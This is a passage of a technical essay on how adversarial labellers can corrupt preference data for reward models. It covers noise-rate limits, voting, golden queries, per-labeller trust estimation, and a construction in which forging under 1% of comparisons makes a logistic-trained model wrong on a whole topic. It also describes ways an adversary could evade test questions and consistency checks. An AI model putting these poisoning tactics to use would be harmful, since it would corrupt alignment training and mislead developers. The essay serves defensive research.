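The file with 5,000 vitamin labels on each side shows why randomness helps. A developer who tosses one coin to choose between the two reward functions ends up with an error of either zero or 10%. If the developer tosses a new coin for every vitamin comparison, half of the answers are wrong, and the error is 5% whichever function is correct. A Bradley–Terry reward model can do the same by giving the two responses in each vitamin comparison equal scores. This is the safest prediction because the adversary has made the vitamin labels look like coin tosses.

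A fixed rule could also hedge by agreeing with one function on a random half of the vitamin comparisons and with the other on the rest. The proof that fixed rules can't beat 2η prevents this by putting the whole disagreement on a single repeated comparison that makes up a fraction 2η of all comparisons, so a fixed rule is either always right about it or always wrong.

Blanc shows that such heavily repeated examples are the only obstacle. Without them, the learner can toss a coin once for each possible comparison and use the recorded results as a fixed rule with almost the same error.

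Preference data rarely repeat one exact comparison thousands of times, because developers usually sample new responses. If a comparison did recur that often, the developer could ask someone trustworthy to judge it. So 2η looks too pessimistic for a learner that can use any rule, but I would not extend that conclusion to neural reward models.

A network tends to give similar responses similar scores, so it may well learn a single preference for the whole topic. If that preference is wrong, the network gets the full 10% wrong.

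### The 5,000 bad comparisons under each model

The table below shows the errors for the developer with 5% corruption. The first two columns of figures assume unlimited data, and the last gives the guarantee for minimum disagreement with 100,000 comparisons and a million rules.

| Noise model | Best error, fixed answers | Best error, random answers allowed | Guarantee with 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
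| Random classification noise | 0 | 0 | 0.05% |
| Malicious classification noise | 0 | 0 | 0.05% |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 5.3% | ½ · η/(1 − η) = 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Nasty classification noise | 2η = 10% | η = 5% | 10.9% |
| Nasty noise | 2η = 10% | 3η/2 = 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution | 2η = 10% | η = 5% | 10.9% |

If the developer instead sets a target error of 10%, fixed answers tolerate up to 9.1% malicious noise and up to 5% of either kind of nasty noise. Random answers raise these limits to 16.7% for malicious noise, 10% for nasty classification noise and 6.7% for nasty noise.

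The 3η/2 figure is surprising because fixed rules do equally badly under both kinds of nasty noise. Blanc's proof shows what an adversary gains by rewriting whole records. Suppose one comparison about vitamins and one about sleeping pills each make up 5% of traffic, and the rest consists of thousands of rare comparisons that occur about equally often.

The adversary takes the 5,000 sleeping-pill records and rewrites nearly all of them as vitamin records with false labels. It leaves a few in place with their labels reversed, so that the sleeping-pill comparison looks like one of the rare comparisons. The learner can do no better than guess at random on vitamins, which adds 2.5 percentage points to its error rate. Nothing in the data shows that the remaining sleeping-pill labels are false, and following them adds another 5 points.

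A developer who knew the true distribution of comparisons would notice that the sleeping pills had almost vanished. Blanc gives a learner for developers who know this distribution, and its error approaches η. For each candidate rule, the learner estimates what fraction of the records the adversary must have changed if that rule were correct, counting both contradicted labels and kinds of comparison that appear too often. It then looks for predictions that differ from each candidate by no more than that candidate's estimate. The estimate for the correct rule can't be much above η, so the error of these predictions can't be either.

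The learner can use a clean sample of unlabelled comparisons, somewhat larger than the labelled sample, instead of a full description of the distribution. Many developers choose the prompts and generate the responses themselves, so they would only need to keep a copy that the labellers can't alter. However, nobody has an efficient version of this learner, even assuming a fast way to find the rule with the fewest contradictions.

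*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* showed that a learner that gives random answers can tolerate a malicious noise rate slightly above ε/(1 + ε). Blanc reports that in 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reduced the error to six sevenths of a fixed rule's error with a reasonable sample size, and asked whether one half was possible. Blanc's algorithm now achieves one half, so with 5% corruption the error is 2.6%, compared with 4.5% for the 1999 method and 5.3% for a fixed rule.

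This algorithm maintains a weighted mixture of rules. In each round it searches for the candidate rule against which its current predictions look worst, and adds it to the mixture. To answer a new comparison, it usually takes a majority vote of seven rules drawn from the mixture, but occasionally it uses a single rule. The same algorithm achieves 3η/2 under nasty noise, so a developer who doesn't know which adversary to expect can still beat the fixed-rule limits. But no single algorithm is optimal for both malicious noise and label-only corruption.

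Majority voting is a problem for reward modelling because the majority vote of several reward functions may not itself be a reward function. Suppose three reward functions rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Blanc proves that picking one rule at random from a mixture can't achieve the optimal errors in general. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if the output had to be a single reward function.

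### From malicious to nasty noise

Blanc and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise too, provided the original works for every distribution. If the original has error ε under malicious noise at rate η, the converted algorithm has an error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate.

In the formula, the original guarantee still applies to the share 1 − η of genuine records that the adversary left alone, and the learner may be wrong about everything the adversary removed. With 5% corruption, an error of 5.3% becomes 10%, and 2.6% becomes 7.5%. No general conversion can do better, because 10% and 7.5% are the optimal errors for nasty noise with fixed and random answers respectively.

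For efficient algorithms that work only on one particular distribution, tolerance of malicious noise does not guarantee comparable tolerance of nasty noise, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Under this assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct classes that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The ratio between the two rates can be made arbitrarily large. These classes are built from pseudorandom functions and error-correcting codes and look nothing like human preferences.

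The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning their output doesn't change when the same comparison is added twice with opposite labels. Against such an algorithm, a malicious adversary can cancel a genuine record by adding its opposite. It therefore needs two records to match each replacement by a nasty adversary, one to cancel the old record and one to supply the new one. Minimum disagreement ignores contradictory pairs because every rule contradicts exactly one label in each. Bradley–Terry training does not, because such a pair pulls the two scores together.

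A developer might train several reward models and keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons. The usual proof that this works fails under nasty noise, because an adversary who saw the whole file before corrupting it could have chosen its changes with both the training and held-out parts in mind. Blanc and colleagues found a more complicated procedure that raises the probability of success under nasty noise.

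### The cost of computation

Minimum disagreement is as hard to carry out against an adversary as against random noise, and the shortcuts for random noise no longer work. Kearns and Li show that a method that always comes within a factor r of the fewest contradictions tolerates malicious noise up to ε/(8r). Conversely, an efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise up to ε/r yields a method that comes within a factor 2r of the fewest contradictions.

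For lists of yes/no checks, "Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors" connects the problem to set cover, which asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item. Each set becomes a check, and each item becomes a negative example that fails exactly the checks whose sets contain it. A list therefore rejects all the negative examples only if its sets cover all the items. Positive examples that fail a single check appear in proportion to the weight of that check's set, so the share of positive examples that a list wrongly rejects is proportional to the total weight of its sets.

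An efficient learner that outputs such lists and tolerates a rate of ε/r would therefore find covers whose total weight is within a factor of 2r of the minimum. The standard greedy method, which keeps adding the set with the lowest weight per new item, comes within a logarithmic factor. A learner whose tolerance stayed close to ε as the number of checks grew would do much better than the greedy method, and Kearns and Li considered this a sign that no such learner exists.

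Some classes avoid this problem. If the correct answer depends only on how many of the checks the first response passes, a learner can count the labels for each possible number and predict the more common one. Kearns and Li prove that this procedure tolerates malicious noise at rates up to ε/8.

They also describe a way to make any efficient learner somewhat robust. The method trains the learner many times on small samples, in the hope that one of them is free of corruption, and then keeps the result that contradicts the fewest labels in a larger sample. If the learner needs 1,000 examples and 0.7% of the data are corrupt, about one sample in a thousand is clean, so even this low rate would require training about a thousand reward models. With 5% corruption, fewer than one sample in 10²² is clean.

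Linear reward models allow a more practical approach. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, by Klivans, Long and Servedio, studies halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. A linear reward model produces this kind of rule because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of their feature difference.

The algorithm builds on a simple averaging method, which represents each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, reverses the sign if the second response won, and uses the average of these vectors as the weights. Forged comparisons shift the average most when they all point in the same direction, but this also makes them easier to detect. The algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variation is suspiciously large, it discards the comparisons that lie far out in that direction and repeats the search. When no direction stands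 out any more, it averages the remaining comparisons. Any forgeries still among them point in too many different directions to move the average much.

Klivans and colleagues prove that, for features spread uniformly over a ball in n dimensions, this algorithm tolerates malicious noise at a rate proportional to ε²/log(n/ε). The best previous rate for an efficient algorithm shrank with the fourth root of n. For the wider family of log-concave distributions, including Gaussians, a more elaborate version tolerates a rate proportional to ε³/log(n/ε). If the adversary can change only labels, the tolerable rate is higher, proportional to ε²/log(1/ε), and does not depend on the number of features.

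These rates are far below the theoretical limit. If the hidden constant were one, a reward model with 1,000 features and a target error of 10% could tolerate about 0.1% corruption in the uniform case, while the limit is 9.1%. The assumptions are also doubtful for preference data. A log-concave distribution has a single peak, but comparisons about vitamins, cooking and computer code probably form separate clusters. An algorithm that discards comparisons lying far out in one direction could then remove honest comparisons about a minority topic along with the corrupted ones.

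## How does a share of bad labellers translate into a share of bad labels?

The limits on η apply to the share of bad labels, but a developer worried about bad faith usually thinks of a share of people, such as one contractor in twenty. The adversarial labeller share α is the fraction of people or accounts that label in bad faith. It equals η if everyone labels the same number of comparisons and each comparison gets one label. If the developer also assigns comparisons at random, the result is malicious classification noise, as Awasthi, Blum and colleagues point out in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017).

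### Unequal workloads

In general,

η = α × (average labels per adversarial account) / (average labels per account).

Suppose 1,000 accounts supply the developer's 100,000 labels, an average of 100 each, and 50 of the accounts are adversarial. If those 50 label 400 comparisons each, they supply 20,000 labels. Then α, the share of bad labellers, is 5%, and η, the share of bad labels, is 20%.

With random assignment, a 20% share of bad labels is still below one half, so more data will overcome it. But if the 50 accounts can pick their own tasks, they can supply half the labels on topics that make up 40% of the file. With equal workloads, that figure would be only 10%. Capping the work per account is an easy defence. At 150 labels each, 50 accounts can supply at most 7,500 of the 100,000 labels, so η can't exceed 7.5%.

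The error rates of honest and adversarial labellers also combine as a weighted average. In a footnote, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a pool of two annotators as one annotator whose reliability is the average of theirs, weighted by how many labels each supplies. If adversaries supply 20% of the labels and are always wrong, and honest labellers supply the rest and are right 75% of the time, the pool is right 60% of the time. If the adversaries' share, η, were 5%, the pool would be right 71% of the time.

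The formula also leaves out the role of chance in hiring. If 5% of all available workers are adversarial and the developer hires 1,000 of them, the number of adversaries will usually be between 36 and 64. If the developer instead hires twenty people to label 5,000 comparisons each, there is a 36% chance of hiring no adversaries and a 26% chance of hiring two or more, which means an η of at least 10%. Each adversary corrupts a block of 5,000 labels, so collecting more labels from the same twenty people does not reduce this variation.

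### Majority voting

A developer can also send each comparison to several people and keep the majority answer. Suppose the voters are drawn at random from a large pool in which 10% are adversarial and always answer wrongly, while everyone else always answers correctly. With three votes, the majority is wrong if at least two voters are adversarial, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With five votes, the probability falls to 0.9%.

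Voting helps much less when honest labellers make mistakes. If 10% of labellers are adversarial and always give the wrong label, and the honest ones err 25% of the time, a single label is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5%.

| Votes per comparison | Wrong, α = 10%, honest labellers never err | Wrong, no adversaries, honest labellers err 25% | Wrong, α = 10%, honest labellers err 25% |
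|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 15.6% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

With three votes per label and 10% adversaries, the labels are about as accurate as single votes from honest labellers. The error that adversaries add grows from 7.5 percentage points with one vote to 9.4 with five.

Assuming a flat error rate of 25% also overstates how well voting works, because honest mistakes cluster on close comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, when the better response leads by less than about 0.22 points, 10% adversaries are enough to make most labels wrong, and adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

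Every extra vote also uses a label that the developer could have collected on a new comparison. With 100,000 labels, the developer can cover 100,000 comparisons with one vote each or 33,333 with three. For a million rules and the 10% share of adversaries above, the earlier bound for minimum disagreement guarantees an error of at most 0.06% with single labels and 0.14% with three votes, if honest labellers never err. If they err 25% of the time, the figures are 0.28% and 0.42%. By these bounds, if the learner can find the best-fitting rule, the developer should use each label on a new comparison and accept the noise.

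Voting is more useful when contributors choose or write their own comparisons. Suppose 5% of the file consists of forged comparisons with false labels, and the developer sends each one to two more randomly chosen people. If 5% of those people are adversarial and the others never err, the false label survives only when at least one of the two is adversarial, which happens just under 10% of the time. Voting therefore reduces forged comparisons with false labels from 5% of the file to about 0.5%.

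Voting can also help algorithms that need clean labels, as many efficient ones do. But the number of votes needed per comparison to get every label right grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If 10% of labellers are adversaries and the honest ones never make mistakes, it takes 23 votes per comparison, or 2.3 million labels in total, to have a 95% chance of labelling all 100,000 comparisons correctly.

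Awasthi and colleagues avoid this growth in labelling. Their algorithm first trains a rule on a small sample of comparisons that each get many votes. It then looks for comparisons that this rule gets wrong, asking one labeller at a time and dropping a comparison as soon as the votes agree with the rule. It trains a second rule on a sample rich in those mistakes and a third on comparisons where the first two disagree. The final answer is the majority vote of the three rules. If clearly more than half the labellers are perfect, the average number of labels per comparison stays constant as the dataset grows, and no labeller has to label more than one comparison. As with Blanc's majority votes, however, the result may not be a reward function.

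### Many labels from one person

So far the developer has ignored who gave each label. That information is useful even if no two people see the same comparison, because a person who lies often enough to matter will have an unusual labelling record.

Suppose honest labellers prefer a response that suggests a blood test to one that recommends a brand of vitamins 70% of the time, and each labeller judges 100 such comparisons. Honest labellers' individual figures will vary around 70% by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If 5% of labellers choose the brand every time, the pooled figure drops to 66.5%, but they can be identified by their individual figures of 0%. To stay within two standard deviations of the honest average, they have to choose the blood test about 61% of the time, which lowers the pooled figure by less than half a point.

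Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant made this idea precise in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017). Their example was a phone keyboard, where a group of users might conspire to influence the suggested words. A fraction α of sources is adversarial, and each source supplies n observations. They proved that the learner can estimate the true frequencies with an error proportional to α/√n, so quadrupling the number of labels per person halves the error. Even infinitely many sources cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof requires α below 1/900, and their main algorithm takes time exponential in the number of possible outcomes.

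*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that handles any adversarial share α below one half, though its theorem covers only shares up to 0.4. For a given set of outcomes, the algorithm compares each source's frequency with the median source's and deletes sources at random, with a higher chance of deleting those far from the median. In the paper's analysis, each deleted source is adversarial with probability at least 95%. The number of sources needed is proportional to the number of possible outcomes and to 1/(α² log(1/α)).

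Jain and Orlitsky show that a learner that ignores which source each observation came from cannot avoid an error of α. The error bound for their own algorithm has a large constant, so at α = 5% it falls below α only when each source supplies about 30,000 labels. This requirement looks like an artefact of the proof, because in their simulations, with up to 49% adversarial sources, the algorithm performed almost as well as one given the identities of the bad sources.

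Reward modelling faces bigger obstacles than the constant. These algorithms estimate a table of frequencies, whereas a reward model has to score responses it has never seen. They also require honest sources to draw from nearly the same distribution, and honest labellers may not meet that requirement even if random assignment gives them similar comparisons, because their tastes can differ. Qiao and Valiant show that if honest sources differ from the target by some amount, the learner's error cannot in general fall below twice that amount, no matter how much data each source supplies.

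### When most labellers are adversarial

Once at least half the sources are adversarial, knowing which source gave each label is not enough to identify the honest ones. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain why in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, using the example of people who rate items. The adversaries can behave exactly like the reliable raters, except that they shuffle the items' names before rating them. The data then contain two or more equally coherent groups of raters, and identifying the honest group requires outside information.

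In theory, a handful of trusted answers, which Awasthi and colleagues call golden queries, is enough to get correct labels from a mostly adversarial crowd. Suppose 60% of labellers are adversarial and the other 40% are always right. If more than 60% of the crowd gives the same answer to a comparison, some of those people must be honest, so the answer is correct. Otherwise, at least 40% of the crowd chose each answer, and the developer asks an expert and ignores everyone who answered wrongly. That removes at least 40% of the crowd, all of them adversarial, so honest labellers make up at least two thirds of the rest.

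One golden query therefore restores an honest majority when α, the share of adversarial labellers, is 60%. In general, Awasthi and colleagues need at most 2/(1 − α) golden queries, which is ten when α is 80%. The number of labels per comparison grows only with 1/(1 − α).

The argument depends heavily on honest labellers being perfect. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) illustrates how a crowd can go wrong with a survey question on which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, when it is Harrisburg. The paper's algorithm allows honest labellers to err and still needs only a constant number of trusted answers. The paper also covers a version in which workers say which of two examples is more likely to be positive, much as preference labellers say which response is better.

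However, Zeng and Shen's guarantee requires an honest labeller's chance of error on every comparison to stay below (1 − α)/16. This limit is 1.25% with 80% adversaries and only about 6% even with none. Under Bradley–Terry, honest labellers err more often than that whenever the responses are less than 2.7 points apart. So for ordinary preference data, tolerance of an adversarial majority is mostly theoretical.

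Steinhardt and colleagues assume much less about honest raters. Their ratings must be independent and, on average, higher for items that are clearly better. If ratings are either good or bad, a 60% chance of each being right is enough. The algorithm arranges the ratings in a table with a row for each person and fills in the gaps by assuming that the rows follow only a few patterns. All reliable raters share one pattern, so the developer can rate a few items personally and keep the rows that best agree with those ratings.

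The number of ratings each person must give does not grow with the number of raters, but it grows with 1/((1 − α)³βt⁴), where β is the fraction of items the developer wants to select and t is the tolerated loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If the hidden constants were one and α were 60%, selecting the best tenth of responses with a loss of 0.1 would take about 1.6 million ratings from each person and 5,500 from the developer. Selecting the best half with a loss of 0.3 would take about 3,900 from each person and 60 from the developer. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the number of ratings required from each person is higher than necessary. The method also only selects good items from those already rated, so a developer could use it to clean a dataset but not to score new responses.

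### Adversaries in the Bradley–Terry model

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, use the Bradley–Terry model to study how to find the best K items on a fixed list. Honest labellers follow the model's usual formula, and adversaries reverse its probabilities. If an honest labeller prefers A with probability 73%, an adversary prefers B with probability 73%.

A developer can tolerate any share α of adversaries below one half. When the developer knows α, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2α)², as in Angluin and Laird's theorem. Compared with an honest crowd, the developer needs 1.6 times as many comparisons with 10% adversaries, 25 times as many with 40% and 100 times as many with 45%. When α is unknown, the number of comparisons needed by the algorithm that Suh and colleagues propose grows with 1/(1 − 2α)⁴, and they leave open whether a better method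 exists.

These adversaries are weaker than they sound. An answer from the mirror-image formula has the same distribution as an honest answer with its label flipped, so a 10% adversarial population produces the same data as a faulty tool that flips 10% of labels. A real attacker would probably care about one item more than the others. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker who inserts made-up comparisons during collection can put a chosen candidate at the top of the ranking.

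Recent work estimates each labeller's reliability while training the model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value t for each labeller, who prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−t(r(A) − r(B))).

A labeller with trust value t = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, one with t = 0 chooses at random, and one with t = −1 is an adversary whose choice probabilities are reversed. Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together. An adversary who always lies ends up with negative trust, so the model reverses the lies and uses them as evidence. This needs no extra votes, because the labellers don't have to judge any of the same comparisons.

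The data alone can't show which labellers are adversarial, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with equal trust in every labeller and all rewards at zero, so that the larger group determines the direction of the first training steps. They simulated every mixture of reliable, random and adversarial labellers in a group of ten. The method learned rewards with the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered adversarial ones, did no better than chance when the two were equal in number, and learned reversed rewards when adversarial labellers outnumbered reliable ones. Every simulated labeller supplied the same number of labels. If workloads differed, the group that supplied more labels would presumably determine the sign, since the first steps average over labels.

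A clever adversary would lie only some of the time. In another simulation by Hosseini and colleagues, one labeller in four reversed their answers only a quarter or half of the time. The rewards still came out the right way round, but the model gave this labeller a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so it could no longer use the reversed answers as evidence.

Cao and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. For each label, their method combines the labeller's estimated reliability with the model's estimate that the label is correct. Suppose the model gives a label a 20% chance of being correct. The method raises that to 69% if the labeller's reliability is 90%, and to 27% if it is 60%. It weights the training loss by these combined probabilities, then resets each labeller's reliability to the average probability across that person's labels.

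Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators. They trained two small language models directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. The length-adjusted share of responses that an automatic judge preferred to a reference rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B. Nobody planted adversaries in the dataset, so the gain shows only that the method copes with ordinary unreliability. Their proof that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities assumes that the model already predicts correct preferences perfectly. They warn that if the model starts out badly wrong, the method may assign high confidence to the false labels.

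Other methods use different evidence about labellers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability from conflicting verdicts on the same comparison, which means paying for repeated labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users responses from a stronger and a weaker model and keeps the labels of users who tend to prefer the stronger one. *CleanRM* (2026) combines noisy feedback with a few clean labels, the same kind of outside information that the crowdsourcing theorems require. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead looks for ways of combining preferences that give labellers less reason to lie.

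### Test questions with known answers

Annotation companies often mix in comparisons whose answers they already know and drop labellers who get too many wrong. This catches people who click at random or lie about everything, but it works badly against an adversary who is honest except on one topic.

Suppose vitamins make up 5% of comparisons and an adversary lies only about them. The developer gives each labeller 20 test questions drawn at random from the usual mix. There is a 36% chance that none of them is about vitamins, in which case the adversary gets a perfect score. On average the adversary gets one wrong. An honest labeller who makes mistakes on 5% of all questions has exactly the same distribution of scores, so no number of such tests can separate the two by total score.

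A theorem by Awasthi and colleagues on finding bad labellers has a similar gap. Their algorithm is guaranteed to identify all the good labellers, those who err on at most a fraction ε of examples, only if they make up at least half of the labellers and every bad labeller errs on at least 4ε. The vitamin adversary errs on 5% of examples, so the guarantee applies only if good labellers err on at most 1.25%.

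A developer who suspects a topic can test it directly. If the test has ten vitamin questions and three mistakes mean failure, an honest labeller with a 5% error rate fails about 1% of the time and the adversary always fails. But the developer has to guess the topic. Asking ten questions on each of 200 topics would take 2,000 questions per person, while the average account in the example supplies only 100 labels.

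To find out only whether a topic is under attack, the developer can pool the answers. If each of the 1,000 accounts answered one vitamin question, an honest crowd would get about 50 wrong, give or take 7, while a crowd with 50 adversaries would get about 97 wrong. The developer would then know that something was wrong with the vitamin labels, but not which accounts were responsible.

Good test questions are also hard to write for preference data. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements, that the answer be highly certain and that the question look like the ordinary ones. In an experiment on the survey platform Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to pick a specified answer. But the first requirement excludes close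 comparisons, so an adversary can lie about those and still pass every test.

Another check, which needs no known answers, is to test whether annotators agree with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose it in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They model a poor annotator as someone who tosses a coin on some comparisons and answers carefully on the rest, and the coin tosses will often contradict earlier answers. A deliberate liar, however, can answer consistently. If an honest labeller prefers the better response 73% of the time and decides afresh each time, two answers to the same comparison will match 61% of the time. Someone who always picks the advertised brand will match every time, and so will look more careful than the honest labeller.

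With golden queries, the developer doesn't have to guess the topic, because the expert is sent only the comparisons on which the crowd is split. If honest labellers never erred, every split would mean that someone had lied. If they err 25% of the time, three voters disagree on 56% of comparisons even when nobody is lying, so the expert would have to review more than half the dataset.

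## Do the limits hold for the loss that reward models are trained on?

The limits on η assume that every comparison has a correct label and that the learner chooses the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. But honest labellers often disagree, and reward models minimise the Bradley–Terry loss instead. Both differences reduce the corruption that a reward model can tolerate. When honest labellers are almost evenly split, a small adversarial minority can reverse the majority preference. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, forging fewer than 1% of the records can make a linear reward model wrong about a whole topic.

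### Which preferences a minority can reverse

Suppose honest labellers prefer the better of two responses with probability p, and adversaries prefer it with probability q. With equal workloads and random assignment, adversaries supply a share α of the labels on each comparison, so the better response wins a fraction

(1 − α)p + αq

of the time. This is a simple case of the mixtures that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe, in which groups with different tastes contribute to the same data.

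If adversaries always choose the worse response, q is zero, and they reverse the majority when p < 1/(2(1 − α)). This is the earlier ceiling for honest disagreement, solved for p instead of the corruption rate. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap equals ln(p/(1 − p)), so the adversaries can reverse every comparison with

reward gap < ln(1/(1 − 2α)).

This is a direct calculation from the Bradley–Terry formula, not a published theorem. The last column of the table also assumes that the rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point.

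| Adversarial share α | Reversible if the reward gap is below | Honest labellers' agreement at that gap | Share of comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 53% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.22 | 56% | 13% |
| 20% | 0.51 | 63% | 28% |
| 30% | 0.92 | 71% | 48% |

With a target error of 10%, the developer in this example can tolerate only about 8% adversaries, no matter how much data there is. If honest labellers never erred, the developer could tolerate almost half.

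A developer who knows an upper bound on α can tell which preferences the adversaries cannot have reversed. If a response wins more than (1 + α)/2 of the time, most honest labellers must prefer it, even if every adversary voted for it. For α = 10%, the threshold is 55%. This test requires either many labels on the same comparison or a good estimate from similar ones.

The adversaries also shrink the reward gaps in comparisons they can't reverse. With unlimited labels, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the observed odds. If 5% of labellers always choose the worse response, a true gap of three points becomes 2.25 and a gap of six becomes 2.90. No fitted gap can exceed ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so the reward model scores a superb response only slightly higher than a good one.

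The formula treats each comparison separately, but a reward function has to fit them all with one score per response. Suppose A leads B by 0.1 points, B leads C by 0.1, and 10% of labellers are adversaries who always choose C over A but judge the other pairs honestly. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can fit. If every pair has the same number of labels, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses by total wins, which still puts A first, though its lead over C shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.05. The adversaries would have to lie about the other pairs as well to put C first.

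### Why reward models don't count contradictions

Minimum disagreement minimises the number of labels that the reward model contradicts. A tiny change in a network's weights usually leaves this number unchanged, so an optimiser cannot use it to choose which way to adjust them. The logistic loss replaces the count with a smooth function, ln(1 + e^−z) for each label, where z is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser. Summed over the labels and divided by ln 2, this loss is never smaller than the number of contradicted labels. If the scores are linear in the weights, the loss is also convex, so gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest possible value.

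But the logistic loss increases with the size of the contradiction. It is 0.74 when the model contradicts a label by 0.1 points and 300 when it contradicts one by 300 points. Minimising the loss may therefore produce a model that contradicts many labels slightly to avoid contradicting a few by an enormous margin.

For a single label, the gradient of the loss with respect to z never exceeds one in magnitude. In a linear model, however, the gradient with respect to the weights is also proportional to the difference between the two responses' features. A forged comparison between two very different responses can therefore outweigh many honest comparisons between similar ones.

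### Less than 1% corruption, 10% error

Long and Servedio prove this weakness formally in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*. They consider linear rules with a margin γ, so every genuine example lies at least γ from the boundary when examples are scaled to length at most one. For any ε and γ up to 1/8, they construct a case with malicious noise at a rate of 16εγ in which every learner that minimises a convex substitute for the contradiction count has a probability of at most e^(−c/γ) of reaching error ε, for some constant c. The theorem covers the logistic loss, with or without the usual penalties on large weights.

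Their construction needs only two features, which could be general quality and medical caution. Suppose that in 90% of genuine comparisons, the better response is one unit higher in quality and the two are equally cautious. The other 10% are about vitamins, and in these the better response is only 0.01 units more cautious and the two are equal in quality. Honest labellers always choose the better response. With ε = 5% and γ = 0.01, the theorem's noise rate is 0.8%, so the adversary controls about 800 of 100,000 records. In half of the comparisons it submits, the response marked as better is one unit less cautious than the other, and in the rest it is one unit lower in quality.

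The correct rule contradicts only the 800 forged labels, while a rule that penalises caution contradicts about 10,300. Minimum disagreement therefore selects the correct rule by a wide margin.

Logistic training gets the sign of the weight on caution wrong. When this weight is zero, every label on caution pulls on z with equal strength. The combined pull on the weight is then proportional to 9,920 × 0.01, or about 99, upward from the genuine vitamin records and 400 downward from the forged caution records. Because the loss is convex, the weight that minimizes it must be negative. The reward model then gets every genuine vitamin comparison wrong, which is 10% of the total.

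The model doesn't recover because doing so would increase the total loss. To give the better vitamin responses a three-point lead, the weight on caution would have to be 300. Each of the 400 forged caution records would then add 300 to the loss, for a total of 120,000. Treating all the genuine vitamin comparisons as ties adds less than 7,000.

The theorem complements the result of Diakonikolas and colleagues that minimising a convex penalty once can fail when the adversary changes only labels. Long and Servedio had already shown that random label flips defeat boosting methods based on a convex loss, but they fixed the noise rate first and then chose a margin small enough to cause failure. Here the margin is fixed first, and the tolerable noise rate shrinks in proportion to it.

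They also found an efficient algorithm that tolerates slightly more malicious noise by not minimising a convex loss. The rate it tolerates is proportional to εγ√log(1/γ), compared with εγ for earlier methods. The algorithm combines majority votes of random linear rules, so its output may not be a reward function.

The failure depends on responses having nearly identical features even though honest labellers see a difference between them every time. In a linear Bradley–Terry model with moderate weights, responses 0.01 units apart would be close to a tie, so honest labellers would disagree about them. A developer who trains only the last layer of a network could still have this problem, because the fixed features may represent an important topic poorly. If training adjusts every layer, the network can learn features that place those responses further apart.

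### Large neural reward models

Some of the limits hold because the corrupted data is not enough to identify the right reward function. These limits also apply to neural reward models, whatever loss they are trained on. Nobody has established how close ordinary training of a large network comes to them.

There is reason to expect a network to do better than a linear model. If a network could score every kind of comparison independently, minimising the logistic loss would make its predicted preference rate match the observed rate for each kind. It would then side with the majority, as minimum disagreement does. In the vitamin example, such a network could learn the forged comparisons without changing its answers to the genuine ones.

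However, the same flexibility lets a network memorise false labels, particularly when each comparison has only one label. Its predictions on new comparisons then depend on which training examples it treats as similar, and the theorems on linear rules don't cover that. The loss is also no longer convex in the weights, so proofs that rely on convexity don't apply.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

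Researchers have proposed several changes to the loss or the data, each suited to a different kind of corruption. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume the mildest kind, random classification noise, and a known flip rate η. They work mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the change in a response's log-probability during training as its reward and puts it into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the correction also works for ordinary reward models:

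corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss(label as given) − η × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2η).

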